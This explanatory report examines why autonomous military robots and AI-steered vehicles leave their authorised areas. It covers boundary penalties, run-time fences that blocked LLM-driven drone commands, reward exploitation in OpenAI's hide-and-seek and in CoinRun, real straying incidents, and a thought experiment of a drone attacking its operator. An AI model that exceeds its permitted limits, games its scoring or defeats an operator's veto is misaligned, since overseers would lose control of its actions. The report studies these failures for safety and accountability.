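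Two of these findings probably also apply to military boundaries, although none of the tasks involved one. Models missed more dangers when the safe plan needed extra steps, as going around a closed area usually does. They also had particular trouble with dangers that come from social rules, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. The edge of an authorised area is also set by a rule, and at sea a camera can't detect it because the water looks the same on both sides.

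Ramos Silva and Burke tested something closer to a departure. They told 11 language-model configurations, each flying a simulated drone, to go to a point 50 kilometres north. The order did not mention a boundary, but the destination was far outside the permitted zone. Each configuration received the order five times on each of two autopilots, for a total of 110 trials. The model declined in 48 trials. In the other 62, it tried to send the drone, and a separate fence program blocked the command every time. A crossing would not have counted as a departure in the sense used here, because a person had given the order. But the trials show that without the fence, the models' refusals would have kept the drone inside the zone less than half the time.

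*PEACE* uses a similar fence. A simple geometric check outside the language model compares each movement command with a permitted area around the take-off point, cancels any command that would take the robot outside it, and reports the failure so that the model can plan again. This is a hard boundary enforced by a run-time monitor, a small separate program that overrides the robot when it is about to break a limit. The monitor still depends on a correct boundary and a correct reading of the robot's position. If a commander changes the area during the flight, someone has to update both the fence and any copy of the boundary among the mission rules in the model's fixed message.

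### Rules that outrank the boundary

Many robots have safety rules that override the planner, and engineers have to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. They may well rank avoiding a collision above staying inside the authorised area. If a ferry is heading straight for a patrol boat that is 40 metres inside the boundary, and the only clear water is on the other side, the boat should probably cross, and most commanders would approve. They might be less pleased if the boat crossed because its software mistook a flock of birds on the radar for an obstacle.

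Lost-link rules can cause longer departures. A common rule is to fly straight home when the radio fails, but a straight line between two points in an authorised area can run outside it. For example, an L-shaped block of airspace might have arms 4 kilometres long on the outer side and 1 kilometre wide. If a drone loses its link near the tip of one arm and heads for its base near the tip of the other, it cuts across the corner between them, and about 3.5 kilometres of its 5-kilometre route lie outside the block.

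The case closest to a programmed exit is a drone that an engineer has programmed to fly straight home if its radio fails. If its authorised area is L-shaped, the straight route can cross ground outside the L. The engineer was planning for a failed radio and the officer who drew the area was thinking of other aircraft, so the drone leaves because of the two decisions combined. To find the problem in advance, someone has to test the fallback from every part of the area and repeat the test whenever the area changes.

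### Goals that lead over the line

A robot's goal may itself require it to leave the area. Suppose a robot has instructions to stay within 200 metres of a vehicle and to stay inside the area. It can follow both until the vehicle is more than 200 metres past the boundary. After that it must break one of them, and which one it breaks depends on how engineers entered each instruction in the software.

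Other badly specified goals are harder to spot. The patrol boat that plans its own night in the bay has to report as many vessels as possible. If its software counts reports instead of ships, the boat can raise its total by losing sight of a ferry and finding it again, and the best place to do that may be outside its authorised area. The planner is then working correctly, but with a formula that doesn't match what the navy wanted.

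*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this problem in OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders gained 1 point for each step in which all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' points were the reverse. Both sides learned by playing against each other. Some hiders learned to leave the environment altogether while shielding themselves with boxes, one of the tricks the researchers did not want. This kept them out of sight, and the points for hiding did not depend on where a hider was.

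The researchers used a soft boundary to confine play, a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square. According to Packt Hub, which summarised OpenAI's notes, the hiders ran away in rare cases when there was no such penalty. They are therefore an example of a goal with no boundary, and they don't show that a learned policy will accept a penalty when the gain is large enough. The size of the penalty would still matter, as would how often it applied. A hider gains 2 points for each step it spends hidden instead of seen, so it would recover a single 10-point penalty in five of the 144 scoring steps in each game, but a 10-point penalty at every step would always exceed the gain.

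### Learned policies in new conditions

A learned policy can lose the ability to do its task in unfamiliar conditions. *Leap-VLA* (2026), a control system for robot arms, completed only 53.5 per cent of its test tasks under extreme lighting and 55.6 per cent on tables with unfamiliar surfaces. A vehicle whose vision fails in the same way may leave its authorised area by mistake.

The robot can also keep moving skilfully towards the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this as happening when a system still has the abilities it would need to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different one.

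*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in a video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The network controlling the character had learned to run right, which had earned the same points in training as fetching the coin.

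The researchers then changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The character reached the wall 114 times, and went through and kept going each time. In training the wall had always been solid, so the network never had to learn to stop there. A second network, which estimated how many points were still to come, gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall. Anyone using those estimates to predict the character's behaviour would have expected it to stay there.

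In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained a character to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs. Training had left open whether the goal was a colour or a shape, and the researchers found out which one the network had learned only when they separated the two.

The same thing could happen with a boundary. If every practice area for a patrol boat ended in shallow water, a boat that had learned to avoid shallows would score as well as one that had learned to stay inside the line on its map. The boat that had learned to avoid shallows might then cross the line on its first mission in an area that ended in deep water.

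Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that ordinary training can leave a policy pursuing the wrong goal. If scores run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training situations in which the wrong goal leads to worse results than the right one, such a policy loses at most α on average, because it loses at most 1 point in each of those situations and nothing in the rest. Training is never perfect, and it may end with any policy whose average score is within a small amount ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, it may therefore end with the policy that pursues the wrong goal. For example, if the wrong goal leads to worse results in 1 of every 1,000 training situations, the average loss is at most 0.001, well within a tolerance of 0.01.

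More varied training can help greatly. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the character went for the coin far more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an automatic opponent to find the situations where a policy fell furthest short of the best possible result, then trained the policy on them. In simple grid worlds this reduced the problem without eliminating it. Both remedies require engineers to be able to simulate the situations that reveal the wrong goal, and the automatic search also needs a correct score in each one. These are small games, and the CoinRun researchers arranged the coincidence on purpose, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often a military robot would learn the wrong goal.

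Improving one part of a robot can make it more likely to leave its authorised area. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a planner that values the wrong things will pursue them more competently if its predictions improve. For the robot following the suspect vehicle, if better driving raises its chance of success outside the area from 0.9 to 0.95, the crossing plan's score rises from 35 to 40, and the penalty needed to keep the robot inside rises from 67 to 72.

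Robots that take written instructions can also stick to what they did in training. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested π0.5, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot-arm movements. It succeeded in 750 of 800 attempts at standard simulated table-top tasks. The researchers then changed the instruction without moving the objects. When the new instruction named a different place to put something, such as the stove instead of the plate, π0.5 failed in all 260 attempts. The standard tasks mostly pair each table layout with a single instruction, so a network can do well on them using only the camera images.

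Other tests gave similar results. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), robot models given a new target nearly always carried out the original action on the original object, and *Leap-VLA* reported in November 2026 that its system still went back to the trained task. Hou and Zhao raised success on one new task from 3.75 to 90 per cent by training on that task alone. On five new tasks they reached only 28 per cent, and success fell to 4 per cent when they added the 40 standard tasks to the training. These tests all used robot arms at simulated tables, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for vehicles. But a commander who changes a robot's patrol area by sending it a new sentence needs it to follow that sentence instead of repeating what it was trained to do, and these networks lacked that ability.

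### Several robots together

Robots that would each stay inside their authorised area alone can force one another out of it when they operate as a group. Four boats travelling side by side, each programmed to keep at least 100 metres from its neighbours, take up at least 300 metres. If they enter a channel where the authorised area is 250 metres wide, and the spacing rule takes priority over the boundary, at least one boat must leave the area unless they change formation. Each boat's log will still record that it kept the required distance.

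Learning makes such effects harder to predict. In the hide-and-seek game, hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers had learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders then learned to lock up the boxes too. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* acknowledges that the researchers had not known their environment allowed some of these strategies. Each side's behaviour was useful only as a response to the other's, so testing one player alone would have missed it.

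In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Ilachinski (2017) considers unforeseen behaviour of this sort virtually certain in sufficiently complex systems. Each added robot also multiplies the number of situations that engineers would have to test. If one robot can be in 1,000 situations that matter, four robots can be in a trillion (1,000⁴) combinations of them.

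### Telling the causes apart

In most of these cases, a person watching from the shore would see a robot cross the boundary in much the same way. The causes differ in what the software estimated at the time (loosely, what the robot "believed") and in the traces they would leave in a complete record of readings, plans, scores and messages. A real departure may have several of these causes.

| Cause | What the robot "believed" | What a complete record would show |
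|---|---|---|
| Penalty too small | It was crossing, and the gain was worth the penalty | A correct position, and a crossing plan that won with the penalty included |
| Hard boundary applied too late | It still had a permitted plan | Permitted plans up to the last moments, then none, with the robot moving too fast to stop |
| Ordinary position error | It was just inside the line | A logged position inside, and an outside track such as radar a few metres beyond the line |
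| False satellite signals | It was safely inside | A satellite position that disagrees with compass, speed, depth or landmarks |
| Boundary missing or wrong in the data | No line was there, or the line was somewhere else | A correct position outside, no penalty or deleted plan, and a mission file that differs from the order |
| Higher-ranking rule | It had to avoid a collision or return home | A lost link or a collision warning just before the change of course |
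| Badly specified goal | It was doing its job well | A high or rising score while the robot did something its commanders did not want |
| Learned policy unable to cope | Often a mistaken picture of its surroundings | Readings unlike those in training, followed by erratic or unsuitable movements |
| Learned policy with the wrong goal | Nothing that a person could read as a goal | Normal readings and skilful, steady movement, with no scores to compare |
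| Language model not told of the boundary | The plan fitted the message it had received | The full message, without the boundary, and the model's reply |
| Several robots interacting | It was keeping its distance or following its own rules | A normal log for each robot, and a conflict that appears only when the logs are put together |

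## What do recorded cases show?

In most publicly recorded cases, a military robot strayed because its radio link failed, its software had an error or a person made a mistake. None of the accounts shows a robot's planner comparing routes inside and outside the authorised area and choosing one outside. The machine that came closest to leaving by its own choice was an unarmed learning robot in a British science centre. Two famous stories about armed robots turning on their own side are wrong.

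### Two aircraft that lost their operators

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter built by Northrop Grumman, took off from Patuxent River in Maryland on a test flight. It had almost nothing to decide for itself. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, it was one of six that the Navy was testing for reconnaissance, and it had a preprogrammed route over a nearby annex called Webster Field. About 75 minutes after takeoff, the operators lost their link to it. Engineers had programmed the helicopter to return to base if that happened, FlightGlobal reported, but it flew 23 miles north-west, away from the base, and entered the restricted airspace around Washington about 40 miles from the city.

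The operators switched to a second ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. Regaining control took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the Navy later said that fighters had nearly taken off to intercept the helicopter.

The Navy named the cause about three weeks after the flight. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!*, citing Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as its software was about to start the lost-link routine, and the software abandoned the routine. One admiral called this a "software logic flaw". The Navy restricted the other Fire Scouts' flights and expected them to resume in early September with corrected software.

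Extensive testing can miss such a fault because it appears only when a command arrives while the software is switching to its lost-link routine. If, for illustration, the switch takes half a second and operators send a command every 30 seconds on average, a command will arrive during the switch in about 1 link loss out of 60. A test team that cut the link 40 times would have roughly an even chance of never seeing the fault, since (59/60)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.51.

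The Fire Scout therefore left its area through an error in explicit programming.

The MQ-9 Reaper that the US Air Force shot down over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009 was not self-directing either. A crew flew the large armed drone remotely. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the crew lost control of it during a combat mission and that it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A piloted aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north, where it hit a mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

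Pentagon documents disclosed by WikiLeaks nearly a year later revealed more details. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which draws partly on the New York Times' account of the documents, says that an F-15E fighter fired a missile at the Reaper and that the drone was heading for Tajikistan. The Air Force acted before it could leave the country. The service had promised to convene a board of investigation, but the board's findings do not appear to be public. The Register says only that the drone failed to follow its safety protocols. Seventeen years on, it is still unclear why the crew lost control, why the Reaper kept flying towards the border, and whether it had already left the airspace assigned to its mission.

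### Drone boats in testing

The US Navy's experimental drone boats are closer to self-directing robots, since the Pentagon wants a fleet that can move in swarms without human command. Several tests in 2025 went badly.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine in the morning. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post critical of Anduril. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but complained in its own follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military. Four sailors added warnings.

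A demonstration off California in July ended in a collision, Reuters reported the following month. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic made one of the boats, and its rival BlackSea Technologies made the other. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention.

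A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error. The failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. In these tests, one company could build a boat and another could supply its autonomy software, so each product might work alone but fail when combined. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, so the only published explanation comes from one anonymous source. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

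In August a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen of the Navy's boats drifting off California for nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, which relays a Reuters report. Either the boats still needed outside instructions or their designers had chosen stopping as the fallback, and in both cases the boats were less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests.

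None of these reports mentions a boat leaving its test area, though an idling boat can drift out of one without being ordered to move. As far as the reports show, nobody ordered the towed boat's sudden acceleration either.

### Departures in 2026

The best-documented military cases of 2026 involve Ukrainian attack drones that strayed into the Baltic states. Ukraine was striking Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, some of them up to 1,000 kilometres from its own territory. At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March, one drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, but injured nobody. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that another had exploded in south-eastern Latvia about an hour earlier, and that a third had come down in Lithuania on Monday night that week.

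Latvia's government resigned in May over its handling of the drone incursions. The following week, on 19 May, a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot down a drone over Estonia with a single missile. By the start of December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, had counted 39 drone entries into Estonian airspace, most lasting only minutes, on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

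These crossings count as departures only if Ukraine did not plan them. Ukraine says it uses Russian airspace to reach its targets and did not deliberately send drones through Estonia. Herem said the surviving wreckage gave no evidence against this, and he listed human or technical errors in setting the drones' routes among the possible causes. This suggests people chose the routes in advance and the drones had little freedom to choose others.

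The most likely cause is Russian interference with satellite navigation. Estonia's military reported heavy jamming and spoofing (transmitting false signals) on 19 May. Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia* reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry accused Russia of redirecting the drones into the Baltic states. But a transmitter that protects a port may also push a drone off course without anyone aiming the drone at Estonia, and Military Times found it unclear whether the redirection was deliberate. Long flights also magnify small navigation errors.

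More than eight months after the first Estonian crash, Herem was still listing possible causes. One drone had flown over Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia near the village of Krabi on 11 November, and he had no confirmed explanation for it. To tell spoofing from a mistyped route, investigators would need the drone's planned route and its record of the positions it calculated, but a drone built to explode on arrival may leave little to examine.

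Of the 2026 cases, the one involving the most capable machine is the least explained. On 20 March an armed drone boat washed up on a beach in Ordu province, on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Yaylali (2026), in *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey*, identifies it as an AEGIR-W from the American company Sierra Nevada Corporation, which can run fully autonomously or under an operator's direct control. Navy specialists found it still operational and carrying a warhead, so they had it towed about four kilometres out to sea and blew it up. It was the fifth stray drone boat on Turkish shores since September 2025, and the earlier ones were Ukrainian Magura boats.

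Yaylali does not say who launched the AEGIR-W, which mode it was in or why it came ashore. It can run autonomously, so it may have been steering itself, but it may also have lost contact with its operator and drifted.

A crash that April shows that an advanced machine can fail for an ordinary reason. General Atomics' YFQ-42A, a semi-autonomous jet intended to fly alongside piloted aircraft, crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company's review found the autopilot had made a miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying. The accident was not a departure, and the company's explanation involves no choice of mission or route.

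### Two civilian robots that got out

Gaak was one of 12 small robots in a "survival of the fittest" experiment at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England. Some of the robots were predators and others prey, and they had been learning from their encounters in front of visitors since March 2002. That June, staff took Gaak, a predator, out of the arena. The Independent reported at the time that Noel Sharkey, the professor in charge, left it for 15 minutes and returned to find that it had forced its way out of its enclosure. It had gone down an access slope and through the front door. The Age reported that a visitor nearly ran it over at the main entrance to the car park, as quoted in Lemonodor's *'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid* (2002).

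A 2016 essay republished on OxPol, the Oxford politics blog, later added to the story. In the essay, Gaak crosses the car park and reaches the M1 motorway, where a motorist nearly hits it. The essay also describes Gaak moving along the barrier until it finds a gap, whereas The Independent reported that it forced its way out.

Gaak chose more for itself than any other machine here whose behaviour is reasonably well recorded. Sharkey said that its ability to navigate out of the building had surprised everyone. The reports give no technical cause, and they describe a physical fence but no boundary in its software. A robot that has learned to keep moving and get past obstacles will treat a gap in a fence like any other opening and keep going outside. That would make Gaak an example of a robot with a goal but no programmed boundary. Saying that it "escaped" assumes that it distinguished inside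 from outside, and nothing in the reports shows that it did.

The Russian company Promobot told a similar story in June 2016 about a robot it was developing to greet and guide customers. The robot was learning to move around by itself at a test site in Perm. *‘Marketing’ Robot Escapes Russian Training Area, Gets Lost* quotes the company's co-founder as saying that an engineer drove in and forgot to close the gate. The robot rolled about 165 feet to a street, where its battery ran out and it blocked traffic for about 45 minutes.

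By the company's account, it identified the cause, a human mistake, almost immediately. But the escape may have been a publicity stunt. Manufacturing Business Technology pointed out that the robot's screen was lit in every picture even though its battery was supposedly dead. BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt* found it suspicious that photographers were on hand and gave away their pictures without asking for credit, and that the company was about to show the robot at a technology conference in September. BGR conceded that none of this was proof. Still, the case is too doubtful to use as evidence of how learning robots behave, and even if the escape was genuine, it mainly shows that somebody left a gate open.

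### SWORDS and the drone that killed its operator

In April 2008 a story spread online that armed American robots had turned their guns on soldiers in Iraq. The robots, called SWORDS, were bomb-disposal robots about a metre tall, each with a remotely controlled gun mount on top. The US Army had sent three to Iraq, and they never fired a shot there, according to an account in Strange Horizons, an online magazine best known for science fiction.

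The rumour began at a robotics conference, where someone asked an Army official, Kevin Fahey, why the Army had withdrawn the robots. Fahey said that a SWORDS had never opened fire unexpectedly, but that at least once "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Popular Mechanics published the remark on 9 April. Other websites turned it into headlines about robots aiming at their comrades and attempting a rebellion.

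Foster-Miller, the manufacturer, called the story an urban legend. It said that no uncommanded movements had occurred in Iraq or elsewhere during that period, and that Fahey's comments were hypothetical. It admitted to three "minor movement issues" in earlier tests in the United States. The reported causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that shut down to avoid overheating. Foster-Miller had a commercial interest in denying the story, and its claim that Fahey was speaking hypothetically fits badly with his words. The Army also never fully explained why it stopped using the robots, which left room for rumours.

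A SWORDS robot may well have moved when it should not have, but it could not have chosen to attack soldiers. An operator controlled its movements and its gun, and it had no software for choosing targets. A fault in the radio link or the wiring could still have made the gun swing towards someone, which would have been dangerous.

The second story has even less evidence behind it, since nobody died and no drone or simulation behaved as described. It spread in 2023 as news that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a test. In the usual telling, the drone scored points for destroying targets and attacked the operator because he kept forbidding strikes. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force officer, who later called it a thought experiment. *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) also describes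 it as a thought experiment.

The reasoning in the story is sound as far as it goes, because a plan that removes the operator's veto could score highest if the formula rewards destroyed targets and has no penalty for harming the operator. But a thought experiment can't show whether a real planner would ever generate such a plan. That depends on what actions engineers have made available to it and whether its model of the world includes the operator.

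### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Armed forces often disclose accidents late or only after someone else has done so. An MQ-9 crashed into the sea in the Middle East on 3 September 2023, but the loss did not become public until an accident board published its report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. Another MQ-9 was lost in the same region in 2025 after its crew had flown it for nearly ten minutes without power. That loss became news in August 2026, when *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) described the forced landing and the aircraft's destruction. The drone-boat collision became public through sources and leaked videos.

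The public therefore hears mostly about machines that strayed where outsiders would notice them, such as near Washington, over a NATO country or on a Turkish beach. If a robot crossed its boundary over empty sea and came back, people outside the unit would probably never learn of it.

The Estonian count comes closest to a rate, because Herem compared the 39 entries with the thousands of drones that had attacked targets in Russia near Estonia. The entries would be about 2 per cent of 2,000 drones, or about 0.4 per cent of 10,000. Both figures leave out drones that strayed into other countries or went off course inside Russia. Estonia's radars also detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so some entries may be missing from the count.

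Official explanations can also hide whether a self-directing robot malfunctioned or chose its action, which is the difference that matters most for such robots. If a planner crossed a boundary because engineers had set the penalty for crossing too low, a navy could truthfully announce a "software error", the same words it would use for a fault like the Fire Scout's. A reader could not tell from the announcement that the robot had compared two routes and picked the forbidden one.

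The lack of confirmed cases of that kind is weak evidence that they are rare, because armed forces have so far fielded few robots that could produce one. A large number of recorded missions without such a case would be stronger evidence. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand missions by self-directing boats without a departure would put the rate below about 0.3 per cent, provided that the missions were alike and someone had checked every track. Ukraine's monthly totals for ground robots do not provide this evidence, because most of those vehicles have human drivers and the totals do not show whether any strayed.

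## Why can its makers not say at once why it acted?

The US Navy took about three weeks to announce why its Fire Scout helicopter had flown towards Washington, although people had written every instruction involved. When a self-directing robot leaves its authorised area, its makers also have to reconstruct what its software estimated and which plans it compared. If a learned network made the choice, they may find no reason that anyone can put into words.

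### Predicting an action and understanding it

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study by Holland Michel (2020) for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says people want military AI to be predictable, meaning it does what they expect, and understandable, meaning they can follow its reasons. Predictability matters most to a commander before the robot sets out, and understandability to investigators after it has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

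A system can be predictable or understandable without being both. Engineers came to understand the Fire Scout's flight, but none of them had predicted it. Suppose, by contrast, that a patrol boat steered by a learned network swings wide to the left of red buoys. It has done so in all 200 trials, which puts the true rate of exceptions below about 1.5 per cent for similar buoys in similar conditions. The crew can plan around this behaviour without knowing whether the network responds to the buoy's colour, its shape or the way water breaks around it. They would need to know that to predict what the boat would do at a yellow buoy.

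Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. They stress that even a system with no design fault can produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee when it is deployed. The ground robot that follows a suspect vehicle over the boundary is an example, since its calculations are correct.

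Reliability is a separate matter, because a machine can fail often and still be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of six imaginary self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One car's performance depends mostly on how winding the road is, and another's mostly on fog. Two others have no simple pattern of failure, and perhaps none at all. A passenger can protect herself in the first car by keeping it off mountain roads, but she has no similar precaution to take in the two without a simple pattern.

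Explanation matters more for military robots than the same paper allows. It argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, rather than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. But an army that has lost one robot over the line may have forty more running the same software, and it has to decide that night whether to send them out. If the cause was a mistyped coordinate, the army can correct the file and carry on, but if the network learned the wrong goal, all forty have the same fault.

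### Why a reason is hard to find

In an explicit program, an engineer can search for the instruction that turned the boat and will usually find a condition a person can read, such as "if fuel is below a quarter, go home". A neural network has no line like that. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes on

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

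where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a learned constant and f is a simple fixed function. The code for this takes a few lines, and it could be identical in a network that steers a boat and one that sorts holiday photographs. Everything specific to steering is in the weights, and a single weight may contribute to thousands of unrelated decisions. At one weight per second, a person would need 116 days without sleep to read a network of 10 million, which is small by current standards. She would then know all the numbers and still not know why the boat turned.

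Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the training or the time. For example, a developer can replace a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle if no human, including its developers, can understand it. Wood and Rebera put virtually all systems trained on large datasets in both categories. Training sets part of the program, and people may not know which parts came from human instructions and which the system learned from statistical patterns.

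An explanation may be possible in principle. Engineers can read every weight and repeat every calculation, but they lack a short description of what the calculations amount to. Researchers have started to find such descriptions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is useful, but a maker who depended on the method would have no answer most of the time.

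The sensor data the robot acted on may also be missing. One uncompressed high-definition colour camera produces about 187 megabytes a second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 3 bytes each, 30 frames), or roughly 5.4 terabytes in an eight-hour night. A small boat with several cameras will probably store compressed video, which drops detail that human viewers don't notice. The robot's neural network might have responded to that detail, because small changes in input can produce "chaotic changes in output", according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). If the robot never comes back, investigators have only what it transmitted, which could be nothing if its signals were jammed.

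Even if the recording is complete, the robot may not make the same choice again when engineers feed it back through the software. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes a repeatable measurement as one that the same team can obtain over several trials with the same procedure, equipment, operating conditions and location. A robot at sea meets few of those conditions. A camera image that arrives a few thousandths of a second late will miss one planning cycle and enter the next. Rounding also depends on the order of additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6, and a chip that does many additions in parallel may not always do them in the same order. These differences can change the choice only when two plans score almost the same. If the replayed boat then turns the other way, the recording no longer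 shows what its cameras would have seen from that point on.

Some systems can also change their own programs while operating. Wood and Rebera note that nobody can then be certain afterwards what code was running. Freezing the software removes that problem, but *Liability regimes in the age of AI* treats unpredictability as intrinsic to frozen systems as well.

A robot's components may also come from different suppliers, with one company providing the network that labels objects, another the planner and a third the autopilot. If the network gives a patch of foam a 55 per cent chance of being a rock, and the planner treats anything over 50 per cent as solid, the boat will swerve to avoid the foam even though both products meet their specifications. With five suppliers, ten pairs of components could conflict in this way. Each supplier can truthfully report that its own part worked, and perhaps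 none has the data from all the others. The Navy's drone-boat tests of 2025 reportedly had this kind of problem.

Secrecy can delay an explanation further, even when everyone involved is honest. An armed force may classify the mission file and sensor recordings, while the supplier keeps its weights and training data as trade secrets. The engineers who understand the planner may then lack clearance to see the mission records, and the officers who know the mission may have no right to inspect the planner. Outsiders see less than either group. Official promises of "transparency" do little to guarantee an explanation because, as *Through a Glass, Darkly* explains, the word covers explainability, predictability, reliability and several other things. A ministry could publish a robot's test results and call that transparent without explaining why the robot did something it shouldn't have.

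### What a planner's log can show

A planner that scores its options can leave a record that comes close to a reason. In the case of the suspect vehicle, a full log would show both plans and their scores, 18 for staying and 35 for crossing after the boundary penalty was deducted. An investigator could then raise the penalty to 68, rerun the calculation and see the choice change.

The log of a learned network doing the same job would hold the sensor readings, the steering command and, if the engineers saved them, thousands of unlabeled intermediate values. The investigator couldn't tell from these whether the network had represented the boundary, or whether staying inside it had ever been an option.

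Many robots combine the two, which limits what the planner's log can explain. The planner chose the crossing plan largely because of an estimated 0.9 chance of keeping the vehicle in view. If a network supplied that figure, the log explains the choice but not the estimate, and investigators have to examine the network as well. The log may also be too large to understand easily. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) distinguishes a system's ability to provide information that helps a human understand it from its ability to make a human understand. A log of ten thousand scored routes a second provides plenty of information, but somebody still has to find the three routes that matter.

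### Do after-the-fact explanations match the cause?

When the log doesn't explain an action, the robot's makers can construct an explanation afterwards. DARPA began a large programme on such methods in 2016, according to ORF's *Managing Expectations*. The field aimed to make models easier to explain without making them less accurate, and to help people trust them to the right degree. The programme has ended, but the difficulty remains. An explanation made by fitting a simpler model to a complicated one "inherently differs from the way the AI system actually operates", according to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018). Researchers therefore have to check explanations against cases where they already know the cause, usually because they planted it.

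One common method highlights the inputs that influenced a network's output. A program measures how much the result changes when each part of a picture changes, then colours the parts that mattered. This can help people spot a network that relies on the wrong cues. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who saw its results, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing the highlighted pictures, and 25 did afterwards.

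The method can also mislead. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned. A picture of the network's reasons should then have changed completely. With some popular methods it barely changed, because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the photograph. An officer shown a glowing outline of a fishing vessel can't tell by looking whether it reflects the network's reasons or just the vessel's edges. The method can also fail when evidence is duplicated. If a boat turns whenever its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, and both do, removing either report alone changes nothing. A program that tests them one at a time will therefore give each an influence of zero.

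A different approach asks what change would have altered the action. For the robot that followed the suspect vehicle, there are at least three correct answers:

- It would have stayed inside if the penalty had been more than 67 instead of 50.
- It would have stayed inside if the value of keeping the vehicle in view had been 75 instead of 100.
- It would have stayed inside if its chance of keeping the vehicle in view from there had been 0.38 instead of 0.2.

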